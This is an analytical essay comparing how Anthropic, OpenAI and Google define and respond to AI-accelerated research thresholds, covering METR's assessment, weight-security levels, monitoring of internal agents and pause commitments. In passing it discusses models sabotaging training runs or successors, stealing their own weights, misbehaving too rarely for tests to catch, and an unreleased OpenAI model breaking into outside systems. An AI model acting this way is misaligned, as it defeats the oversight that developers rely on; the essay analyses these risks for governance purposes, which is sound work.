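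METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it also disclosed other facts that might affect trust in its work. Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

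METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

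In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about its risks. In its November 2 filing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still assessing the data.

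METR published its assessment three days later, and the next day Ajeya Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. On November 10 Anthropic amended its filing again, having determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

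Cotra and Anthropic had both concluded that the threshold was crossed, but they disagreed about whether present evidence showed it. The disagreement can be traced through the conditions in Anthropic's July policy.

To decide that the threshold has been crossed, Anthropic must either observe the acceleration or expect it. Cotra thinks it is already observable, while Anthropic relies on expectation. This distinction also explains how the two November documents can both be right, as Zinner points out, since the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. The question in the system card may be an odd one, because a pace of progress belongs to a series of models and the company that builds them, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one model to have reached it.

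The threshold requires the pace of progress to double. METR's central estimate from the index was 1.9×, which is too close to 2×, given the wide interval, to show whether the threshold had been crossed. The published estimates had been rising, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5× or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his post, and at about 1.7× in a later card for a Haiku model. METR got 1.9× by including newer models that Anthropic used internally. A company whose estimates rise like this has good reason to expect to reach 2×, even if it doesn't think it has yet.

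Part of that rise could reflect a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit quite well with a one-time jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If this reading is right, progress has accelerated, but by less than the threshold requires.

The pace must also be double two different baselines, and Cotra's case looks weakest on this requirement. She compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The July policy also requires a comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, the other 20 percent would have happened without it. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the pace without AI would be 1 plus a fifth of 0.9, or about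 1.18. The current pace is about 1.6 times that, which is less than double.

This calculation is crude. If research has been getting harder, the pace without AI might have fallen below the old pace, which would raise the ratio. But it would have to fall to 0.95 times the old pace or lower for 1.9 to count as double. So METR's central figures, taken at face value, put Anthropic near its threshold but not past it, although the upper part of METR's range would put Anthropic past it.

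The cause must plausibly be automated research, and most of the public dispute has been about this condition. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. No one credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late to benefit from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error to reason better.

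METR would presumably answer that other factors helped start the acceleration and that AI is now the main thing sustaining it. That claim is harder to test from outside, and the comparison with OpenAI somewhat weakens it, because OpenAI kept up its faster pace after 2024 without much help from agents. The evidence needed to decide between the two explanations seems to have been redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments use computing power too. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. If that rate has tripled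 while experimental computing power stayed the same, AI must have multiplied research labor by about 7, but a tripling of labor is enough if experimental computing power has tripled too. Allowing for growth in experimental computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

That might still be enough for Anthropic's policy, because the link to automation only has to be plausible and nearly half could count as "a large part". But it makes the comparison with a world without AI harder to pass. It is also unclear how to count computing power that a company bought only because AI had made its researchers more productive.

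Finally, further acceleration must be likely. Cotra's two-point summary of the threshold omits this condition, but much of her post is an argument that it holds. Better models speed up researchers, who build better models, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although its analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted.

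Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks that a doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but not a later shortage, which he had always considered more plausible. Some of the recent speed-up also came from progress being easier than before, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Cotra's own model gives another reason for caution, because if AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace, some of the future gains won't increase the pace further.

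Anthropic's position of November 10 fits the public evidence better than Cotra's does, because it requires only an expectation, which the trend supports. Her claim that the company had already crossed the threshold may well be true, but it depends more on evidence that neither she nor her readers have seen. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a threshold of 2 also leaves the company a good deal of discretion over when to act. Anthropic could have defended either announcing a crossing in August, based on its private numbers, or waiting until 2027. If its July models had already crossed, as METR thought plausible, the determination came almost four months late. In that time, a doubled pace would produce nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

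### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's highest threshold would leave a longer delay. In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticized the Critical level's lagging indicator, which requires progress at five times the old pace for several months. If "several" means six, and progress jumps straight to the fivefold pace and stays there, the post estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would occur before the indicator was met, though these assumptions actually give two and a half. A real acceleration would first pass through two, three and four times the old pace, which would add to the total, and it might not stop at five.

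A model can also reach Critical by being a superhuman research-scientist agent. This criterion is called a leading indicator, but according to the post it is of little use as a warning, because a model that met it would already be better at AI research than the best humans.

The post also objects that nobody could confidently tell whether either condition was true, since OpenAI leaves "superhuman", "generational" and "several months" undefined. Even the best-measured trends are imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms improve has a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range, and recent progress has come largely from later stages of training, which are harder to measure. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty". This slightly overstates the problem, since a fivefold change is larger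 than the threefold range, and METR put some bounds on a much smaller acceleration at Anthropic, though it needed eleven weeks inside the company to do so.

OpenAI had no comparable outside check for GPT-5.5, the model that the post discusses. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, and the US government's CAISI had tested the model's biological abilities. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular had tested its hacking skills, and Apollo Research had tested whether it deliberately underperformed. The system card listed no external evaluator for self-improvement. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI, as Bot Mutiny has reported, but they were looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents and did not test how much those agents speed up research.

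The post proposes that an independent body decide, using METR's time horizon. OpenAI would have to halt once a model could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. The post acknowledges that two months is arbitrary and treats it as more important that the company commit to a number in advance. In May, the horizon was doubling every three and a half months, a rate that would have left about two years to prepare.

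A definite number would remove much of the discretion that Anthropic had in November. But time horizons come from the same kind of task benchmark that Opus 4.6 was already too capable for by that spring. To tell whether a model has reached a two-month time horizon, METR would need a large set of tasks that take people months and are defined well enough to score, and most two-month research projects are not. An outside body could instead judge acceleration from company data, as METR did at Anthropic, but it would need the company's permission to get access and to publish its findings.

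## What crossing the threshold requires for security

When a model reaches an AI research threshold, all three frameworks call for strong security, mainly to keep anyone from copying the model's weights. Google and Anthropic use a scale from RAND, an American research organization, to describe how strong the security should be. OpenAI instead has its own list of security practices.

### Security levels for different attackers

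RAND (2024) defined five levels of security for model weights by the attackers each should stop. To work out what each level would take, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins, and consulted experts about which kinds of attacker could manage each one. A defense against a method generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it.

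| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Keeping weights on servers and off staff computers, logging all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, requiring several people to approve sensitive access |
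| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, a ban on unauthorized devices |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for all weights not in production use |

Protection against insiders begins at SL3, although RAND considers a company's own employees one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3 a company must also assume that attackers have access or abilities it did not expect, so it needs two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

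At SL4 a company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centers. For example, it can use hardware to limit how fast data leaves. The limit relies on a frontier model's weights being enormous and its answers small. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, but that rate still allows a lot of text through. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it was ineffective and would affect them severely.

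The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The goal of SL4 is therefore fairly clear, but the measures needed to reach it are much less clear. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Work on SL5 has since begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at a detailed standard for AI data centers.

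### What each company asks for

If a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls that meet its High standard. The High levels for biology and cybersecurity require the same controls, plus safeguards against misuse.

An appendix to OpenAI's framework describes the security controls. OpenAI must analyze how outsiders or insiders might attack and keep that analysis up to date. It must build overlapping defenses and give employees only the access their jobs require. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI must also vet its suppliers and outside software, keep staff on call around the clock to respond to incidents, test its defenses by attacking them, and have outside auditors check the controls regularly.

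These are sensible practices, but OpenAI does not specify how capable an attacker they should withstand. Some are low on RAND's scale, such as multifactor login at SL1 and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities at SL2. Others, such as approval by several people, are closer to SL3. Two companies could follow the list and end up with very different levels of security. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not set a security standard for its Critical level, and it promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had one. Cybersecurity was the first category to test that promise, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical in that category.

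Google recommends SL3 for its acceleration level and SL4 for full automation of a research team's work. For weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, it recommends its own "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, and constant searching for intruders.

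The security gap between AI research and the other categories used to be wider. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, Google recommended only SL2 for the misuse categories until April 2026. The new "2+" measures are meant to stop much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, so the difference between "2+" and SL3 is now fairly subtle. Google says SL3 may add measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone, harden its infrastructure and stop data from leaving. SL4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data center security.

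Google also specifies that it follows RAND's goals and principles, but not its lists of measures. This is reasonable, since RAND warned against treating the lists as a complete standard. But it means that if Google announces that a model has SL3 protection, outsiders learn which attackers should fail to steal the model and very little about what would stop them.

Under Anthropic's 2025 scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the lower of its two AI research thresholds required ASL-3 security. The upper one required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the model weights from states. The ASL-3 Security Standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programs that attack many targets with familiar methods. It did not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected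 that meeting the ASL-3 standard would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

In 2025, Anthropic would have needed protection against states before it could train or deploy a model at the upper level. The current policy has no such requirement. Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to the whole industry for models that cross its AI research threshold. Under its own plan, it has to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on how to achieve unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. This research is valuable because nobody knew how to provide the strongest kind of protection, but a company can complete it and still have weights that a state could steal.

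SL4 may also be too weak. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make even a team backed by a top-tier state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But RAND's SL4 is meant to stop such states' standard operations, which they can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Stopping the few operations they care about most requires SL5, and a model that can do the work of an entire AI research department would probably attract one of those operations. Google's recommendation of SL4 for full automation has the same problem. Anthropic does leave room for security above SL4, since it would set the requirement according to the strongest plausible attackers who are not themselves bound by credible safety rules.

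### AI research beside biological weapons

The table compares only the security requirements and leaves out safeguards on how people may use a model.

| Framework | AI research | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | High security controls | The same controls |
| Google | SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for full automation | SL2+ |
| Anthropic, 2025 | ASL-3 at the lower level, at least ASL-4 at the upper | ASL-3 for help to novices, probably ASL-4 for help to state programs |
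| Anthropic, 2026, recommendation to the industry | Roughly SL4 | Precautions against opportunistic theft for known weapons, roughly SL4 for new ones |
| Anthropic, 2026, own plan | Research projects on security | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |

Only Google consistently recommends more security for AI research than for biological weapons. OpenAI's security requirement is no stronger for AI research, though it looks more prominent there because OpenAI does not also require safeguards against misuse. Anthropic asks for about the same security in both fields when the likely attackers are equally capable.

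Google gives the most detailed reasons, considering who would want to steal a model, what they could do with it, and whether society could defend itself. Defenses against some biological weapons are very hard to build, so a theft could do great damage. But the people who would gain most from a model's help have low or moderate resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as RAND's SL3 attackers. For cyberattacks, well-resourced states might want the model, but defenders can use AI too, and society can adapt after a theft.

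Exploiting a stolen model that fully automates AI research would take so much computing power that the thief would probably be a state or a large company, and these are also the thieves most likely to succeed. They could use the model to build more powerful ones, against which there may be no effective defense. Google therefore considers SL4 justified despite the harm to innovation.

This reasoning is weak because it assumes that the thief and the user are the same. A skilled hacker could steal a model that is good at biology and publish its weights, and low-resourced groups would then have it without stealing it themselves. Running a stolen model is cheap: RAND estimated in 2024 that it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or around 750 words. Training a new frontier model is much more expensive, with estimates at the time of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million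 for Google's Gemini Ultra. A leak would therefore put the biological danger within reach of far more people than the danger from AI research. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, but in arguing for a lower security level it considers only whether the eventual users could carry out the theft. The recent move from SL2 to "2+" makes this less of a problem.

In May 2025, Anthropic said the danger at its lower weapons threshold came from large numbers of people having access to a model without safeguards. Theft was not its main concern because it thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, was a more likely cause. This helps explain why frameworks pair security with misuse safeguards for biology, since securing the weights doesn't stop a customer who has found a jailbreak.

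Under Anthropic's current policy, the recommended security depends more on the expected attacker than on the field of research. For known biological weapons, where the worry is individuals and small teams with basic training, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For new weapons, it is concerned about well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Such a team might also be able to steal a model, so the recommendation rises to roughly SL4, the same as for AI research.

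OpenAI's stated concern about self-improvement is oversight, and its explanation of the risks does not mention theft. A company could secure its weights perfectly and still lose track of what its own models can do.

### What a thief would still lack

Google recommends only SL3 for the acceleration level, partly because it doubts that stolen weights would be as valuable without the company's own workflows. It therefore thinks the benefits of stronger security may not outweigh the harm to innovation.

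Strict security could greatly limit how much a model helps with a company's research if hardly anyone is allowed to use it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should be authorized to access the weights, while others thought such a drastic limit was unnecessary or impractical. RAND's partial solution, required at SL3, is restricted software that lets researchers use the model without being able to copy it. SL4 requires significantly greater compromises on convenience and productivity.

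Google's argument is a good reason to expect less from stolen weights. But if the workflows and methods produce much of the acceleration, a rival will want to steal those too, and they are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on an important part of it in a short conversation. Limiting how fast data leaves a building would do little to stop that. A thief who obtained both the weights and the methods would have much of what Google expects a thief to lack. Yet the RAND levels in Google's and Anthropic's frameworks are for protecting weights.

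A stolen model that can do everything a research team does could presumably rebuild much of the workflow that the thief didn't get. This supports Google's decision to recommend more security for full automation than for acceleration, even if the exact levels are debatable.

### A security standard for a threat that is not theft

At the lower AI research level in its 2025 policy, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by its own AI systems than about theft. Yet the policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard at that level, which was meant to prevent theft.

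One explanation is that Anthropic wanted to prepare for the upper level, where theft by states would be a serious danger. It had also set an earlier checkpoint, for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Its "intermediate goal" was to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to it, by that point. OpenAI similarly treats High as a milestone on the way to Critical. Security takes years to build, so it makes sense to start before it is needed. If so, however, the lower threshold is mostly a deadline, and a model that reaches it does not itself need the protection.

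Another explanation is that measures against thieves also restrain models. Like an employee, an AI agent doing research inside a company has passwords and access to code, and others rely on its work. Limiting its access and requiring a second person's approval can make it harder for the agent to interfere with a training run or send its own weights elsewhere. Google includes the danger that a model will steal its own weights among its reasons for security, while conceding that RAND did not design its scale specifically for this area of risk. OpenAI strengthened controls of this kind in August 2026 after its unreleased model broke into outside systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments across its research systems.

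This second explanation is plausible in general but fits Anthropic's 2025 decision badly. Anthropic described the threat of sabotage while explaining why ASL-3 would no longer cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. An AI agent that runs training experiments would probably have such access too. Anthropic was therefore relaxing its protection against the employees whose access most resembled that of the model it was worried about. Besides security, the same threshold required a separate argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

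Anthropic's current recommendation to the industry is much stricter about insiders. Under it, developers would show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the company's models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by people and models.

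## What it requires for release, internal use and further development

At OpenAI's High level for AI research, the requirements protect a model's weights and mostly don't restrict its release. Google also sets conditions on release, and Anthropic includes them in its recommendations to other developers. Most of the remaining requirements across the AI research thresholds apply to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it.

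### OpenAI's High level

When a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires secure weights but not safeguards against misuse, which it does require at that level in biology and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, but it has no such rule for self-improvement. OpenAI could therefore build a model that helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, secure the weights, and sell access on the same terms as before.

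Two other parts of the framework complicate this slightly. The first is a general rule that a model at any High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. For self-improvement, however, the risk OpenAI associates with High is that the company will be unprepared for Critical, and no restriction on customers would reduce that risk.

The other involves the Research Category for models that can act at length without human direction. If a model has this ability and also reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI's "potential response" is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2 from April 2025, found it unclear whether OpenAI would ever measure the ability or act on it. Its author tentatively wanted internal use of a model rated High for self-improvement to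 trigger misalignment safeguards directly.

Oddly, this requirement applies to cybersecurity but not to self-improvement. OpenAI worries that an autonomous model with hacking skills could get past the company's monitoring and isolation. But a model that does AI research has less need to break in, because its work already gives it access. The gap may matter little in practice, since a model that codes as well as a good engineer can probably find security flaws too, and would then reach High in both categories.

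The misalignment safeguards are loosely defined. OpenAI could argue that a model cannot act autonomously, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and monitoring systems would catch it, or that it lacks the access to do harm. One argument can be enough if it covers every plausible route to severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI seems willing to accept good behavior in tests as evidence of good values, when a model trying to subvert its safeguards could misbehave too rarely for tests to notice. If a model sabotaged one task in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it 99 percent of the time, but a company that gave it a million tasks would have about ten of them sabotaged.

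### Google's safety case

Google requires a safety case at both of its AI research levels. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptably low in a particular use. An internal governance body, which Google does not name, must accept the safety case before the company releases the model or begins any "high-risk internal deployment", meaning use by its own staff that could enable severe harm. Google's examples of such use include automating AI research.

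The safeguards might include limiting what the model can access, monitoring and auditing its work, and training it further to behave as intended. Google also mentions measures against large-scale misuse by customers. So its AI research levels restrict release, and they apply more broadly than its levels for weapons and cyberattacks, where the safety case covers only external deployment.

Google can keep training a model that has reached either level without first writing a safety case, provided the weights are secure enough. This exemption is difficult to apply when a model helps to train itself. If the model designs its next training run, the work is both further development and automated AI research, which is a high-risk internal deployment. The stricter requirement should presumably apply, but the framework doesn't specify which one does.

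The acceleration level also has a timing problem. A safety case is supposed to come before deployment, but a model reaches this level only through use, so it has already been deployed by then.

Google has two partial remedies. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main levels so that it can prepare a response early. It also has a lower threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that threshold, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses, and adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. These assessments don't require a safety case. The automation level avoids the timing problem because it depends only on a model's ability.

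### Anthropic's arguments about users, staff and models

At the lower AI research threshold in its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. It did not have to apply its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the protections against misuse that it required for models able to help novices make biological weapons. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI added restrictions on customers' use of the model at this level, but only Anthropic had to show that the model itself was safe.

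Anthropic now recommends that any developer crossing its AI research threshold make strong arguments about three possible sources of catastrophe:

- **Outside users.** Access to the developer's products should not make any team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. Well-funded experts should be unlikely to find a reliable jailbreak.
- **Insiders.** The same should hold for employees, who may have less restricted tools than customers and may be able to modify the model. An engineer could, for example, retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.
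- **The models.** The developer should show that its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

The first argument leads to a demanding condition on release. Anthropic recommends safeguards for known biological weapons that can withstand individuals and fairly small teams, but safeguards for AI research would have to withstand a state. A developer without such safeguards would presumably have to limit who could use the model.

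However, Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan includes getting better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it rewards for reporting them through its bug bounty program. That should improve its safeguards, but it does not set a standard they must meet before release. The common reading is therefore mostly right about Anthropic's commitments, although it is wrong about the company's recommendations.

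### Why the controls point inward

A developer worried about biological weapons mainly fears what outsiders will do with its model, so it makes sense to control their use of it. In AI research, the user best placed to cause harm is usually the developer itself, because it has the computing power, code, data and staff to train a frontier model. A customer who asks the same model for help with a training run usually has much less. Google gives a similar reason for treating the two cases differently, noting that different deployments could lead to severe harm.

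A release restriction alone does little to prevent progress from outpacing oversight or a model from sabotaging its successor. If a company withholds a new model from the public for a year but uses it throughout to build the next one, customers can't misuse the model, but both dangers remain, and outsiders have no chance to discover its flaws.

The argument is weaker for customers with enormous computing power of their own, such as a rival developer or a state, because they could use a released model to speed up their AI research without stealing anything. This may be why Anthropic's recommendation covers state-backed users, and it is a good reason not to ignore release altogether.

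For internal use, Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring and disclosure. Besides logging its development work and searching the logs for suspicious behavior, Anthropic plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their inner workings. Its Risk Reports must cover public models and some internal ones, including any new model whose risks significantly exceed those already reported. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

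Anthropic also needs an outside reviewer if a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company. It sees a nearly complete version of the report and can publish its disagreements.

Google must approve a high-risk internal use before it begins, whereas Anthropic can explain its decision afterward. But Google is less open because it does not promise to publish its safety cases, so outsiders may never learn how good the arguments were. Combining Google's prior approval with Anthropic's outside review would be better than either, although the company would still make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can decide without the internal safety group's participation, though the board can reverse the decision.

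OpenAI currently does much more than its High level for self-improvement requires, though nothing in the self-improvement category would stop it from dropping the extra measures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 2026 the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

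### OpenAI's promise to halt

The strongest response to a dangerous model is to stop developing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of these policies. Of the three companies, OpenAI has the most explicit condition. If a model reaches Critical in any tracked category, including self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

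The word "specified" leaves a gap, because a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI closes most of this gap by requiring that a Critical model have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. So development halts until OpenAI has written a standard, and can then resume only with safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient. Since OpenAI writes the standard, it has a lot of control over how long the halt lasts. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that update could have replaced the clause before it applied, but Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity first.

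It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to stop, because it promises to halt development but does not mention use. If a finished model were a superhuman research scientist, OpenAI could stop training it and still use it to design other models. A reasonable reader would expect the halt to cover such work, since allowing it would defeat the clause's purpose, but the clause does not say so.

OpenAI can also relax the safeguards it requires in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of these last conditions,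 although its author does not trust OpenAI to keep them.

Google's framework has no clause requiring Google to halt development. In principle, inadequate security could still stop Google from developing a model further, because the framework makes adequate security a condition of continuing. But Google can count its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, even if it is below the recommended level. The condition would therefore not stop Google if security were weak across the industry.

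### How Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready was broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic now commits to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In both, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the AI research threshold, so this threshold determines when the commitments to delay apply.

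| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as well as theirs |
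| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits the situation that seems most dangerous, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also admits that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence that none of them is close could be very hard to get.

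Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. Suppose Anthropic leads a careless rival by three months and pauses for six to build safeguards. If the rival keeps going, Anthropic resumes three months behind, and the company with weaker protections has the most advanced model in the world. The commitment to delay while in the lead follows the same logic, since Anthropic would use its lead to work on safety but end the delay before losing that lead.

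The second reason GovAI reports is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem when the company also judges the evidence and that evidence is as ambiguous as it was for AI research in 2026. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, after it had removed the automatic pause. That gives this reason some support, but the declaration also had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had before.

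Exceptions made Anthropic's old promise weaker than it looked. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The February rewrite therefore changed the default more than it added a new exception. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless.

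GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic, having weakened its promise to pause, is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken that promise, it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. Pausing would have credibly signaled that the danger was real, and might have pushed governments to solve the collective action problem. If Anthropic instead describes the danger as high in a Risk Report but defends going ahead, the report would probably have neither effect. GovAI also worries that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. It says Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes the problem is collective, and could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

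GovAI still came to see the rewrite more favorably. It doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair defense of admitting the change, but it does not show that pausing would have been a mistake.

The collective action argument also seems weaker for AI research than for weapons. If a rival already sells an equally capable model without safeguards, a terrorist can use that one, and Anthropic's restrictions achieve little. But a careless rival's internal research does not make Anthropic's own safer. If each of the two companies has an independent 5 percent chance of training a dangerously misaligned successor, the chance that at least one will is almost 10 percent. Anthropic adds to the danger even though its rival would have gone ahead anyway. Google seems to recognize this difference. It lists the public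 availability of other models among the factors it considers when judging whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, but omits it from the corresponding list for AI research.

Anthropic could answer that its presence at the frontier makes everyone safer, through its research and its influence on policy. This claim about the company's benefits may be true, but it is difficult to check. Anthropic's policy does at least require more scrutiny when the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk its own models add to that already posed by other developers' models. The company must explain the comparison with its competitors, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

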